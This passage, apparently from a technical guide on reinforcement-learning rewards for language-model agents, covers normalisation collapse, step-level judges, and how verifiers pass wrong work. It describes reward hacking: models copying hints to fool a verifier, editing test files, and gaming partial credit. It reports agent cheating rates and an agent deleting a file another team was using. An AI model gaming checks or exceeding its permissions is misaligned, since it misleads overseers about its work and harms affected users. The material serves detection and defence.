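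Wang's software made the advantages even larger. It treated each step of an episode as a separate sample and computed the mean and standard deviation over all the steps in a group, up to 200. An advantage can reach about 14 with 200 samples, compared with 1.5 with four. The telescoping sum also no longer limited the advantages, because the software divided by the spread of the individual step rewards and never added them up. The largest advantages in the logs were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2 for coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and all three runs collapsed.

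The problem then reinforces itself. Success is rare early in training, so many groups contain only failures, and in those groups the update favours whatever made the agent's predictions come true, such as staying in familiar places. As a result, the agent succeeds less often, and more groups contain only failures. In one logged run, the share of all-failure groups rose from a little over half to 100%. Once every prediction is perfect, the prediction reward stops varying too, and the policy has no signal left to learn from. Wang switched off the division in a run that had already collapsed, but the run did not recover in 50 further updates.

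### What changed when the division was removed

Wang changed one component at a time to find the cause. The table shows success rates of 4-billion-parameter models on 140 ALFWorld games after training.

| Prediction reward | Normalisation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | Ordinary | 44.1% (average of three runs) |
| Yes | Ordinary | 0.7% and 0% (two runs) |
| Yes | Ordinary, but without the all-fail groups | 40.7% |
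| Yes | Separate for each reward, with a cap on the prediction part | 27.9% and 32.1% (two runs) |
| Yes | Mean subtracted only | 52.9% |
| No | Mean subtracted only | 57.9% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward still didn't help, since the model without it scored at least as well. Using the same predictions in an extra imitation loss raised scores at this size, but placebo targets worked equally well.

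Results from other ways of computing the advantage support the diagnosis. PPO with a critic, RLOO, and a method that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch did not collapse when trained with the prediction reward. A variant of GRPO that forms finer groups but still divides by each group's standard deviation did collapse. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* found that dropping the division also removed GRPO's overconfidence on tasks with partly random outcomes.

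These results seem to contradict those of Liu and colleagues, whose model never learned the format without dividing by the standard deviation. In both studies, this division enlarged small differences within a group. The tool-calling model needed to learn from those differences, while the household agent needed to ignore them. A trainer therefore has to decide, for each check, whether it should produce a full-sized update when it is the only thing that varies within the group. A required output format may justify this. A rough indicator of progress usually doesn't, so subtracting only the mean is safer. Separate normalisation is unsuitable for such indicators because it gives each check a full-sized advantage.

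The algebra is certain, but the experiments are narrow. One independent researcher ran them with one main model family, one agent framework and one design of prediction reward, at a quarter of the usual training budget. Most variants were run only once. Each score logged during training comes from 32 games and has an error of up to about nine points. All the comparisons with PPO and the other methods use these scores. Three of the 74 runs had not finished.

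The algebra also explains the size of the advantages better than it explains the collapse. Wang tried a reward for increases in prediction accuracy and another for recalling earlier observations. Both kept varying within groups under ordinary normalisation, and neither run collapsed. Random scores with the same variance as the prediction reward cut success to 23.4% but did not cause a collapse. The dark room seems to require a signal that the policy can raise by its own behaviour, but such a signal is not sufficient, and Wang does not identify what else is needed.

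### Adding step scores or taking the worst

How a trainer combines an answer's step scores matters as much as how it normalises the groups. Cheng and colleagues attribute much of the trouble with learned judges to the usual practice of adding the scores together. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score instead, because they consider a solution only as good as its worst step.

Suppose that a judge gives four steps 0.8, 0.9, −0.6 and 0.7, where the third step is wrong. Before any baseline, the two rules give this credit:

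| Step | Score | Sum from this step on | PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

Under the sum, the wrong step gets positive credit because the next step makes up for it. A fifth step with a score of 0.9 would raise the credit of all four earlier steps. Under PURE, extra steps add no credit, because every step up to the worst one gets the worst score and later steps get zero.

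PURE needs no new machinery in the update. It rescales the scores to

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(-r_j/T)}\; r_i$$

and then adds them up as usual. With the temperature $T$ at 0.1, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score, so the ordinary remaining sum comes out close to the minimum.

Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on about 8,000 problems. When they summed the judge's step scores, training collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 the model's average on five maths tests was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. The judge gave high scores to steps that planned a solution and low scores to faulty attempts to carry it out, so the model learned to write plans without solving the problems.

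| Training signal | Average of five tests | Average without AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome rewards | 48.3% | 45.3% |
| Judge with the minimum | 49.3% | 45.4% |
| Judge with the minimum, plus outcome rewards on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% | 46.0% |

The runs with a judge needed about 30% as many updates as the runs with outcome rewards to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. The mixed signal's five-point lead comes almost entirely from AMC 2023, a set of 40 problems. But on two other base models, its lead was 3.8 and 2.7 points and did not come mainly from AMC.

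Taking the minimum of the step rewards delayed the judge's failure but didn't prevent it. At update 270, the model trained on the judge alone began to write empty or irrelevant answers that the judge scored highly. The minimum favours shorter answers because an answer with fewer steps has fewer chances to contain a bad one. Summing the step rewards can also work, as it did for VeriGate in all-fail groups, though dividing by the standard deviation there can enlarge even the smallest differences in a judge's scores.

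### What to log

The average reward can rise throughout a collapse, so a trainer needs to record the reward's components separately. The most useful quantity is the standard deviation of each component within each group, before normalisation, because it shows which component is driving the update. Wang's software logged only batch averages, so the study does not show how much of the pressure came from the prediction reward and how much from the penalty for invalid actions.

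The share of all-fail groups should be on the same chart. In Wang's healthy runs, it fell to about 25% as the agents improved. The size of the advantages in those groups is worth logging separately from that in other groups. In Wang's runs, these advantages reached 5 to 9 with the division and stayed near 0.1 without it. The code is also worth checking to see which samples share a mean and a standard deviation, because a default setting determined this in Wang's experiments.

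Researchers should plot task success separately even if it is not part of the reward. Cheng and colleagues recorded the share of correct answers in runs trained only on the judge's scores, and could easily see when training failed because that share fell sharply while the scores rose. They also tracked how many of the answers marked correct were repetitive or cut off at the length limit. In one run, there were no answers of either kind until update 361, and training collapsed four updates later.

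Entropy, which measures how varied the policy's choices are, is not a reliable warning sign by itself. It also fell in several of Wang's successful runs, once just before a jump in success. Wang's warning rule requires three signs: entropy has declined, prediction accuracy has reached 95%, and episodes use at least 95% of the allowed steps. On runs not used to set the thresholds, the rule flagged all three collapses 13 to 73 updates in advance and raised one false alarm among eleven runs that did not collapse. The thresholds are specific to that task, but other trainers can look for the same combination of a step score near its maximum, episodes that run to the limit, and success that does not improve.

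## Testing whether the signal is being gamed

The average reward rises when a policy gets better at the task or learns to pass the checks without doing the task. Trainers who catch the second case usually add another check. Whether that helps depends on how the reward combines the checks.

If an answer must pass every check to earn the reward, adding a check can only shrink the set of answers that earn it. The extra check may close a loophole and can't open a new one, but it may also reject correct answers. If ten checks each independently reject 5% of correct answers, only about 60% of correct answers pass all ten.

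If the reward is the sum of the scores from each check, every new check adds a way to earn credit, even for answers that fail all the others. Suppose a trainer adds a point for writing a report file, to encourage an agent to document its repairs. The agent can earn that point by writing an empty file, without repairing the fault.

### Four faults in a set of checks

The `median` function can illustrate four different faults:

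| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| A check passes wrong work | The tests compare results with `==`, and the program returns a special object that Python treats as equal to everything |
| A check fails right work | A test expects the text "2.5", which the request never mentioned, and rejects the number 2.5 |
| The checks miss part of the goal | The program sorts the caller's own list in place, so it returns the right median but reorders the caller's data |
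| Partial credit pays more than finishing | The agent earns 0.25 whenever a failing test starts to pass, and loses nothing when the test fails again |

The fix depends on the fault. The first example needs a stricter comparison, such as one that also checks the type of the result. The in-place sort needs a new test, because the existing tests are all correct for what they measure. The models that inserted the required keywords but never attempted the word problem also exploited a missing test.

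When a test wrongly fails a correct answer, training can make that answer less likely as well as leaving it unrewarded. If one of four attempts passes by a trick, one is correct but fails a faulty test, and two are wrong, GRPO gives the trick an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The correct answer then becomes less likely, along with the wrong ones.

In the partial-credit example, an agent can keep breaking and repairing the same line and earn more than an agent that finishes. To find this fault, a trainer can compare the most an unfinished episode can earn with the least a finished one can earn on the same task. T1's reward is higher for half of a large task than for all of a small one, but the agent can't exploit this difference because it can't swap one task for the other.

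### How a rare false pass takes over

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies what happens when a policy trains against a verifier that accepts some wrong answers. In one case it cites, models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but they often listed each example's label instead. These answers passed because the verifier checked only the labels.

The theory sorts answers into correct answers (total probability $p_G$), false passes (total probability $p_H$) and rejected answers. It assumes the verifier accepts every correct answer, so the average reward is $p = p_G + p_H$. The training objective therefore does not depend on how $p$ divides between correct answers and false passes.

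The simplest case has one problem, one answer of each kind, and a separate adjustable score for each answer. Training on the exact gradient changes the ratio of false passes to correct answers at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G} = (1-p)(p_H - p_G).$$

When the checker accepts both a correct answer and a wrong one, training favors whichever is more common, so a rare false pass becomes rarer relative to the correct answer. But a single trick often works on many problems that each need a different solution. For example, listing the labels passes the check whatever the rule is.

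Suppose there are 100 such problems. Each correct solution has its own score, but the trick has a single score that all the problems share, so every problem pushes it up. The last factor in the equation becomes $p_H - p_G/100$, and the trick gains on the correct solutions whenever it is more than a hundredth as common. If the policy starts with 20% correct answers and 1% false passes, training proceeds like this:

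| Average reward | Correct answers | False passes |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 20% | 1% |
| 26% | 22% | 4% |
| 45% | 17% | 28% |
| 57% | 14% | 43% |
| 81% | 6% | 75% |
| 95% | 1% | 94% |

Correctness improves slightly at first, then falls almost to zero while the reward keeps rising. An early check on correctness would therefore look reassuring.

For policies in general, Moya and colleagues show that the log of the ratio, $z$, changes at the rate

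$$\dot z = p(1-p)\Big[(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\|\bar s_H - \bar s_G\|^2\Big],$$

where $q = p_H/p$ is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Each $\bar s$ is the direction in weight space that makes one group of answers more likely, and $N$ stands for the rejected group. The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also favours false passes over correct answers. The second is never negative and grows with $q$.

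In the example with 100 problems, the first term is −0.01 and the second starts at about 0.048, so training favours false passes. With a single problem and the same starting percentages, the terms are −1 and 0.095, so training works against them. A rare false pass is therefore dangerous only if training favours it. In a simulation with a simple policy, correctness and reward both rose throughout when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

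### Why the training record is not enough

Moya and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to detect false passes from the training logs, even if the logs contain every prompt, answer, verdict and gradient. Suppose two tasks have the same verifier, but all the accepted answers are correct in one task and some are wrong in the other. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so training produces the same logs, and an alarm based on them must go off in both cases or in neither.

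The proof rules out guaranteed detection, but some attempts can still succeed. Someone who knows what the task requires can often see that an answer the verifier accepted is wrong. That knowledge comes from outside the logs, and more verdicts from the same verifier can't replace it.

### A verifier that reads only the last two digits

Moya and colleagues tested the theory on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. Each prompt gives six digits, each 1 or 2, and a rule for replacing each digit with two digits. If 1 becomes 21 and 2 becomes 22, the input 122112 becomes 212222212122. An answer is correct only if all 12 digits are right, but the verifier checks only the last two. Every prompt also contains a hint with a mistake in its first ten digits but the correct last two, so copying the hint produces a false pass.

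Supervised fine-tuning first taught the model to solve the task and to copy the hint. GRPO then ran for 20 rounds, with eight answers to each of two prompts per round. On test prompts, the share of accepted answers rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same thing happened in all five runs and from a second starting checkpoint.

When GRPO began, the model already copied in 39.1% of its answers, more often than it solved the task. The experiment therefore shows how reinforcement learning amplifies a common false pass, but not how a policy finds a rare one.

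In other runs, the training program audited some of the accepted answers by checking all 12 digits. It used the results to estimate the direction in weight space that makes false passes more likely, and moved each update away from that direction. When it audited only a quarter of the accepted answers, it counted each false pass four times to account for those among the answers it had not audited.

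The researchers tried this correction in a plain form and a projected form, which removes the part that would change the average reward, so any probability taken from false passes should go to correct answers.

| Training | Accepted answers audited | Correct | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | None | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with the plain correction | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
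| GRPO with the projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with the plain correction | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| GRPO with the projected correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

The audits accounted for nearly all of the improvement. With projection, correctness reached 85.0% after five rounds, compared with 65.6% for the plain correction, but the final result was no better.

Success with full auditing is unsurprising, because the program then had the true result for every accepted answer. The runs with partial auditing are more informative. With the projected correction, they averaged 72 audits for 320 answers. But the audits were always right, the task was tiny, and the model could already solve it. It is unknown how many audits a long training run on real software would need.

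### Screening tasks before training

It is cheaper to remove faulty checks before training than to correct for them afterwards. Yang and colleagues screened the synthetic tasks for T1, their terminal agent, in five stages:

1. They collected tasks from 15 rounds of automatic rewriting and recorded which earlier task each one came from.
2. A program checked each task's files and ran the task.
3. A language model graded the task on eight dimensions and accepted it, rejected it or marked it as borderline.
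4. The team repaired 6,875 tasks by rewriting only the instructions.
5. The repaired tasks went through the audit again.

The verifier accounts for 45% of the grade. Of this, 20 points are for testing what the instruction asks for, 15 for fairness and 10 for coverage. The reference solution accounts for 25%, the instruction for 20% and the task's training value for 10%. Every dimension except training value also has a minimum score.

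Four faults lead to rejection whatever the total:

- **Hidden requirements:** the verifier demands something the instruction never mentions, so it fails right work.
- **Test leakage:** the agent can find out what the tests contain.
- **Solution shortcuts:** the agent can pass without doing the intended work.
- **Weak verifiers:** the checks are too weak to establish that the agent reached the goal.

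The language model accepted 5,902 tasks, marked 3,251 as borderline and rejected 5,847. Only 39% passed at the first attempt, although the process that created the tasks had already required each reference solution to pass its verifier in a fresh sandbox. A verifier can meet that requirement and still reject other correct solutions or accept wrong ones.

The accepted and repaired tasks total at most 12,777, so the described stages do not account for all 15,000 tasks in the final set. T1 scored about four points higher than the run on the larger synthetic set, which suggests that the screening helped, though the sets also differed in size.

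### How often current agents cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has tested 20 models on 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs that involved cheating. The table combines rates from the tracker with others from the same test that Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

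| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance, but the smaller ones are uncertain. For example, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The test also counts behavior other than fooling a scorer. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

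Cheating rates depend heavily on the situation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested six frontier models and told some agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, 33% of those agents cheated. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* tested older models and found less cheating when the agent had a workable honest alternative. Tasks far beyond a policy's ability may therefore encourage cheating as well as produce all-fail groups.

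The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitoring model may miss cases. All these rates describe finished models in particular tests, so they don't predict how often a policy will exploit a new reward after thousands of updates against it.

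### A test routine for a training run

Before training, the trainer should run the verifier on answers of known quality. These should include an empty answer, the unchanged starting files, a few deliberate attempts to trick the verifier, and several correct solutions that use different methods. The correct solutions test whether the verifier rejects valid work, and the rest test whether it passes answers that should fail.

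During training, some checks should stay hidden from the policy and out of the reward. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a programming benchmark in which agents can easily cheat, for example by editing the test file. For each problem, it holds back 30% of the test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. A program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones may have the visible answers hard-coded, or it may contain an unintentional bug.

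Hidden tests of the same kind as the visible ones share their blind spots. For example, checking a `median` function's output on more lists would not reveal that it reorders the caller's data. Gabor and colleagues found that a language-model judge detected clear cases of cheating very well and that hidden tests added little. Some hidden checks should therefore examine something the visible ones ignore, such as which files the agent changed. Once a hidden check becomes part of the reward, the trainer needs a new hidden check to replace it.

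Detecting tampering requires separate records. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) start every episode in a fresh workspace, track file changes and log which files the agent opens. These records can reveal that an agent altered the scoring program or read data it was not supposed to see. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, plants loopholes in terminal tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. The measured rate of loophole use is reliable for the planted loopholes but less informative about others.

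People should then read the episodes that earned a high reward but failed a hidden check, and decide which of the four faults explains each one. They should also read a random sample of episodes that passed every check, because hidden checks miss some false passes. They should read a sample of rejected episodes too, to find correct work that the verifier failed. In the example with 100 problems, about one accepted answer in 21 was a false pass at the start. Reading 20 accepted answers would have given a 62% chance of finding at least one false pass, and reading 100 a 99% chance. Penalising unwanted content in a model's visible reasoning can make that reasoning less informative.

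If there are too many episodes for people to read, a language model can search them for cheating, but the trainer needs to measure the model's errors. AISI estimated how many cases its monitor misses by testing it on cheating that people had found. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) removed false alarms by having people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported.

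Finally, the trainer should plot average reward against true success at regular checkpoints, on the same held-out tasks. True success has to be measured with audits or hidden checks that the reward doesn't use. The margin of error is up to about 10 percentage points with 100 audited episodes per checkpoint, and about 5 with 400. The signal is still useful if reward and success rise together, but if reward rises while success stays flat or falls, the policy may be exploiting a check. Normalisation can also cause a collapse, so the trainer should read some episodes before changing the verifier.

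After repairing a faulty check, the trainer should return to a checkpoint from before true success began to fall. In the example with 100 problems, correct answers peaked at about 22%. At that point, a group of eight attempts had an 86% chance of containing a correct one. By the last row of the table, the chance had fallen to 11%, so all eight attempts would fail the repaired check in most groups.

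## Deciding whether a richer signal is worth building

Step checks, judges and teachers cost money to build, run and audit. Training on an outcome reward for more episodes sometimes gets the same result for less money, so a trainer should first find out what is limiting the current policy.

### Measuring the problem

A reasonable start is to sample 64 episodes from the current policy on each of a few hundred tasks and run every available check. Each task's success rate matters more than the average. For an article published by the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use training tasks. Several wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

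If all-fail groups are common, larger groups may be enough, without a richer signal. At a success rate of 2%, a group of 64 attempts contains a success 73% of the time. Even 64 failures in a row don't show that the model can't solve a task, because at a success rate of 4.6% this happens one time in 20. If further attempts also fail, a person should try the task without seeing the solution, to check that the task is possible.

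The third measurement is how often the checks agree with each other and with final success. Checks that always agree are redundant, and a check can be accurate but irrelevant to success. If 12% of the episodes that pass a check succeed, and so do 11% of those that fail it, rewarding it will probably do little for success. The trainer should make this comparison within each task, because easy tasks raise the pass rates of all the checks. If the policy never solves a task, the comparison is impossible, and the trainer has to use easier versions of that task instead.

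Poor working is a separate problem from low success, and a short training run with outcome rewards may fix the working. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, such training often made the working worse on puzzles but improved it on the hardest MATH problems. On those problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, and two measures of the working also rose: causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

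### Easier tasks and better starting data

When a policy never succeeds, some step rewards fail along with the outcome reward. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model a map with ten branches of ten points each and asked for the path from the centre to a given endpoint. The model never found it. They tried two methods that score each step by sampling continuations and a third that rewards variety among the attempts, but none produced a success.

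The step scores failed because, when every continuation fails, the estimated chance of success is zero before and after each step, so no step gets any credit. When the continuations came instead from stronger models that solved 65% or 85% of these problems, more than half of the step scores were nonzero, but the policy degenerated into repeating characters and words.

Mixing in an equal number of easier maps, with five branches of five points, solved the problem using outcome rewards alone. The choice of easier maps mattered because maps with two branches taught the model to try only two branches, and maps with very short paths taught it to look up the answer without searching. The experiment did not include a program that checks whether each move follows a real connection. Such a program can give credit even when no attempt succeeds, so the result is evidence against continuation estimates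 on unsolved tasks, but not against every step check.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) report a case in which step credit helped a lot. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on one competition problem. A judge gave credit for reaching any of five milestones in the known solution, with larger rewards for later ones. They also changed the starting model by fine-tuning it towards the correct answer or away from it.

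| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome reward | Step credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Fine-tuned towards the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Fine-tuned away from the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Step credit made training work for the unmodified model, but better starting data with a plain outcome reward did nearly as well. The six-point gap between 92.2% and 85.9% could be chance, since each figure comes from only 128 test samples. Larger groups might also have helped, because 64 attempts at a 3.9% success rate include at least one success 92% of the time. The judge had milestones for only one problem, which the researchers used for both training and testing, and nobody knows how much work it would take to produce equally good milestones for thousands of problems.

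In a second experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter model had to produce a film quotation that it initially wrote 0.5% of the time. Outcome rewards raised this to 10%, and credit for getting close raised it to nearly 50%. After fine-tuning raised the starting rate to 14%, outcome rewards reached 98.7% and credit for getting close did worse, probably because a near miss earned almost as much reward as the exact quotation.

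These results suggest first sampling more attempts if the policy sometimes succeeds. If it never does, they suggest training on easier tasks that need the same skill, then fine-tuning on worked solutions. Step checks are worth considering when none of these options is available, or when the steps themselves must be right.

### What each signal costs

The cost of writing and auditing checks before training is small per task if one program can check every task, as an arithmetic checker does, but large if each task needs its own checks. Most of the people Barber and Denain interviewed about prices said a whole task, including its verifier, costs $200 to $2,000.

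The other kinds of overhead grow with the number of episodes. Running a program usually takes little compute, and the chess checks lengthened each update by only about 3%. A judge or teacher has to read every episode, but reading a token takes much less compute than writing one. Continuations take the most compute because the policy has to write them, and they made each update about five times slower in Prakash and Buvanesh's experiments.

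A learned judge also needs training data, though not necessarily step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on 3,200 solutions, each labeled only with its outcome. The judge reasons about a solution, labels each step and predicts the outcome, but is rewarded only for the prediction. This lowers the cost of labeling, but the judge still needs an audit.

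Compute prices vary with the service and the model. OpenAI bills its reinforcement fine-tuning by training time, so hard problems cost more because the model reasons longer about them. It also tracks the tokens that model graders use. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that an agent's episode costs $1.50, based on 100,000 tokens at $15 per million output tokens. Mechanize has a commercial interest in concluding that expensive tasks are worth buying. The token price charged to customers is also probably higher than the cost of running the hardware.

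### A budget for 10,000 tasks

Suppose a trainer has 10,000 agent tasks with working outcome verifiers, plans 64 episodes for each, and pays $1.50 per episode. Training costs $96 per task, or $960,000 in total. Step checks would add $20 per task for writing and auditing, and $0.05 per episode for running them. The same $96 would pay for (96 − 20) / 1.55, or about 49 episodes per task. The checks break even if 49 episodes with them teach as much as 64 without, which means making training 64/49, or about 1.31, times as sample-efficient.

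In general, let $B$ be the cost of the outcome-only run, $F$ the cost of building the signal, $c$ the cost of an episode and $d$ the extra cost of scoring it. The break-even gain is

$$g^{*} = \frac{1 + d/c}{1 - F/B}.$$

The next table applies this to other signals. All figures except the $1.50 are illustrative assumptions. Having the judge or the teacher read an episode costs $0.30, and continuations make each episode five times as expensive.

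| Signal | Building cost per task | Extra cost per episode | Episodes per task for $96 | Break-even gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | $0 | $0 | 64 | 1 |
| One checker for all tasks | $1 | $0.05 | 61 | 1.04 |
| Checks for each task | $20 | $0.05 | 49 | 1.31 |
| More elaborate checks for each task | $50 | $0.05 | 30 | 2.16 |
| Judge, including an audit | $5 | $0.30 | 51 | 1.27 |
| Existing teacher | $0 | $0.30 | 53 | 1.20 |
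| Continuations | $0 | $6.00 | 13 | 5 |

If the checks cost $96 or more per task, no gain can recoup that cost in a single run. The judge from Kwok and colleagues made robot training about 1.8 times as sample-efficient, which is above the threshold of 1.27, but its gain on MATH was 1.1, which is below it.

The size of the training budget matters as much as the price of the checks. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize that training uses about $2,400 of compute per task. With that much compute, even $200 of step checks per task would break even at a gain of 1.13, if running them still adds a thirtieth to the cost of an episode.

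The conclusion reverses for small models. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Thinking Machines Lab's service at $0.44 per million tokens. If generating the text brings the total to $1 per million, a 10,000-token maths solution costs one cent, and 64 attempts at each of 10,000 problems cost $6,400. A checker that takes $10,000 of an engineer's time costs more than the whole run. If ten runs share the checker, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each, and the break-even gain falls to about 1.19.

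The formula assumes that both signals can reach the same success rate. If the outcome-only run's success rate would stay at zero, more episodes won't help and the comparison is meaningless. If the run with the richer signal levels off at a lower success rate, as can happen with a misleading pass rate, its early lead saves nothing.

### Whether step labels are necessary in theory

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask how many episodes a learner needs if it sees only each episode's total reward. The learner has a fixed set of $n$ episodes that an older policy produced. Each episode has $H$ steps with hidden rewards, and the outcome is their sum. Given a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, the learner picks the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the observed totals. This is like working out grocery prices from many receipts that show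 only the items and the total.

The main assumption is coverage. For any step, let $C$ be the largest factor by which the new policy can be more likely than the old one to reach a given state and take a given action there. If the true reward function is in $\mathcal{R}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the fitted rewards $\hat r$ satisfy

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

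where $J(\pi)$ is the true expected reward of policy $\pi$, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the estimate from the fitted rewards, and $\lesssim$ ignores a constant factor. The learner can fill in the missing step rewards and run any method that needs them. Outcome labels are therefore no harder to learn from than step labels, except for factors that grow as a power of $H$.

Surprisingly, $C$ concerns single steps rather than complete sequences. Suppose an episode has ten steps with two actions each, the old policy chose at random, and the new one always takes the first action. If the state is just the step number, $C$ is 2. The new policy is 1,024 times as likely as the old one to produce its complete sequence, and earlier analyses depended on that much larger ratio.

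The proof works because episodes reach the same state from different beginnings and then continue in different ways. Errors in the fitted rewards could cancel within one episode. But if the totals are accurate for all combinations of beginnings and endings, the error in each half must be nearly constant.

That argument fails for ordinary text generation because the state is all the text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single steps then amounts to coverage of complete episodes. In the ten-step example, $C$ becomes 1,024, and it doubles with every further step.

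The outcome also has to be a sum over steps, whereas a proof succeeds only if every step is right. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) proves that when the outcome isn't a sum, a learner may need on the order of $2^H$ episodes for a task with $H$ steps, even with good coverage. For example, opening a combination lock with 20 two-way switches can take about a million attempts if the only feedback is whether it opened, but at most two with feedback on each switch. Pretrained models usually start out much better than guessing. A policy that independently gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time completes all of them about 36% of the time.

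Ren and Xie show that outcome labels add a factor of $H$ that no algorithm can avoid, even when the outcome is a sum. For an agent that takes 100 steps, this could be a factor of 100, which matters in practice even if theorists may treat it as minor, since the budget above depended on a factor of 1.31.

Jia and colleagues cover only fixed data and leave training on fresh episodes to later work. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) find a similar near-equivalence for fresh episodes in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, under their own coverage condition. They also construct two-step problems where the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the complexity of the reward if training uses only outcomes, but polynomially if it uses step rewards.

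None of these theorems includes the price of a label or describes GRPO, which never fits a reward function to past totals. They show that missing step labels aren't always a fundamental obstacle, but a trainer can't use the theorems to decide whether $20 of checks is worth buying.

A second result in the paper by Jia and colleagues is more directly useful. A trainer who estimates step rewards from continuations should reward each step by how much it changes the expected outcome. Maximising the sum of these changes leads to the best policy. Rewarding each step by the expected outcome itself can, in some problems, lead to a policy that loses at least a third of the achievable reward.

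### A fair comparison

A pilot can estimate the gain in sample efficiency before a trainer pays for checks on all the tasks. It should compare an outcome-only run with a run that uses the checks, giving both the same starting checkpoint, tasks and total budget. The outcome-only run can then spend the money saved on checks on extra episodes, which in the example gives it 64 per task, compared with 49 for the other run. Comparing the runs after the same number of updates would make any expensive signal look better than it is.

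The two rewards should be compared by success on new tasks, judged by a check that neither reward uses. The comparison should include pass@k as well as pass@1. Suppose one model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while another solves each task on half its attempts. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with 16 attempts per task the first still solves 50% and the second solves almost 100%. Further training can build on the second model's correct attempts at almost every task, compared with only half the tasks for the first.

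An evaluation should report results separately for each kind of task, because an overall gain can hide a loss on one of them. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) compares two mixtures of training data on logic problems, and one scores 5.5 points higher on pass@1 and 7.6 higher on pass@128. That mixture gained 9.2 points of pass@1 on deduction but lost 2.5 on induction, and both confidence intervals exclude zero. The paper also tests six weights for the step reward at a nearly constant training budget. With no step reward, performance on abduction (inferring an explanation from observations) fell below the pretrained model's, and a weight of 0.2 restored it. Comparing only full weight with none would not have shown that such a small weight was enough.

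Each setting needs several runs with different random seeds, which can be hard to afford with a paid judge. Yu and colleagues could not repeat the training run that rewarded sufficiency because the calls to the judging model cost too much. The pilot's budget should include these repeats.

### Random rewards as a control

Even a large, repeatable improvement doesn't prove that the reward taught the model anything about the task. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models with GRPO and set the reward for each answer by a coin toss, so the reward carried no information about whether the answer was correct. The tasks were newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the improvement.

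The researchers tested checkpoints from different points in the model's original training. The main results after 500 updates were:

| Checkpoint | Accuracy before | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of general pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 5 billion tokens into the next stage, with more maths and other selected text | 13.5% | Not given here | 26.8 points |

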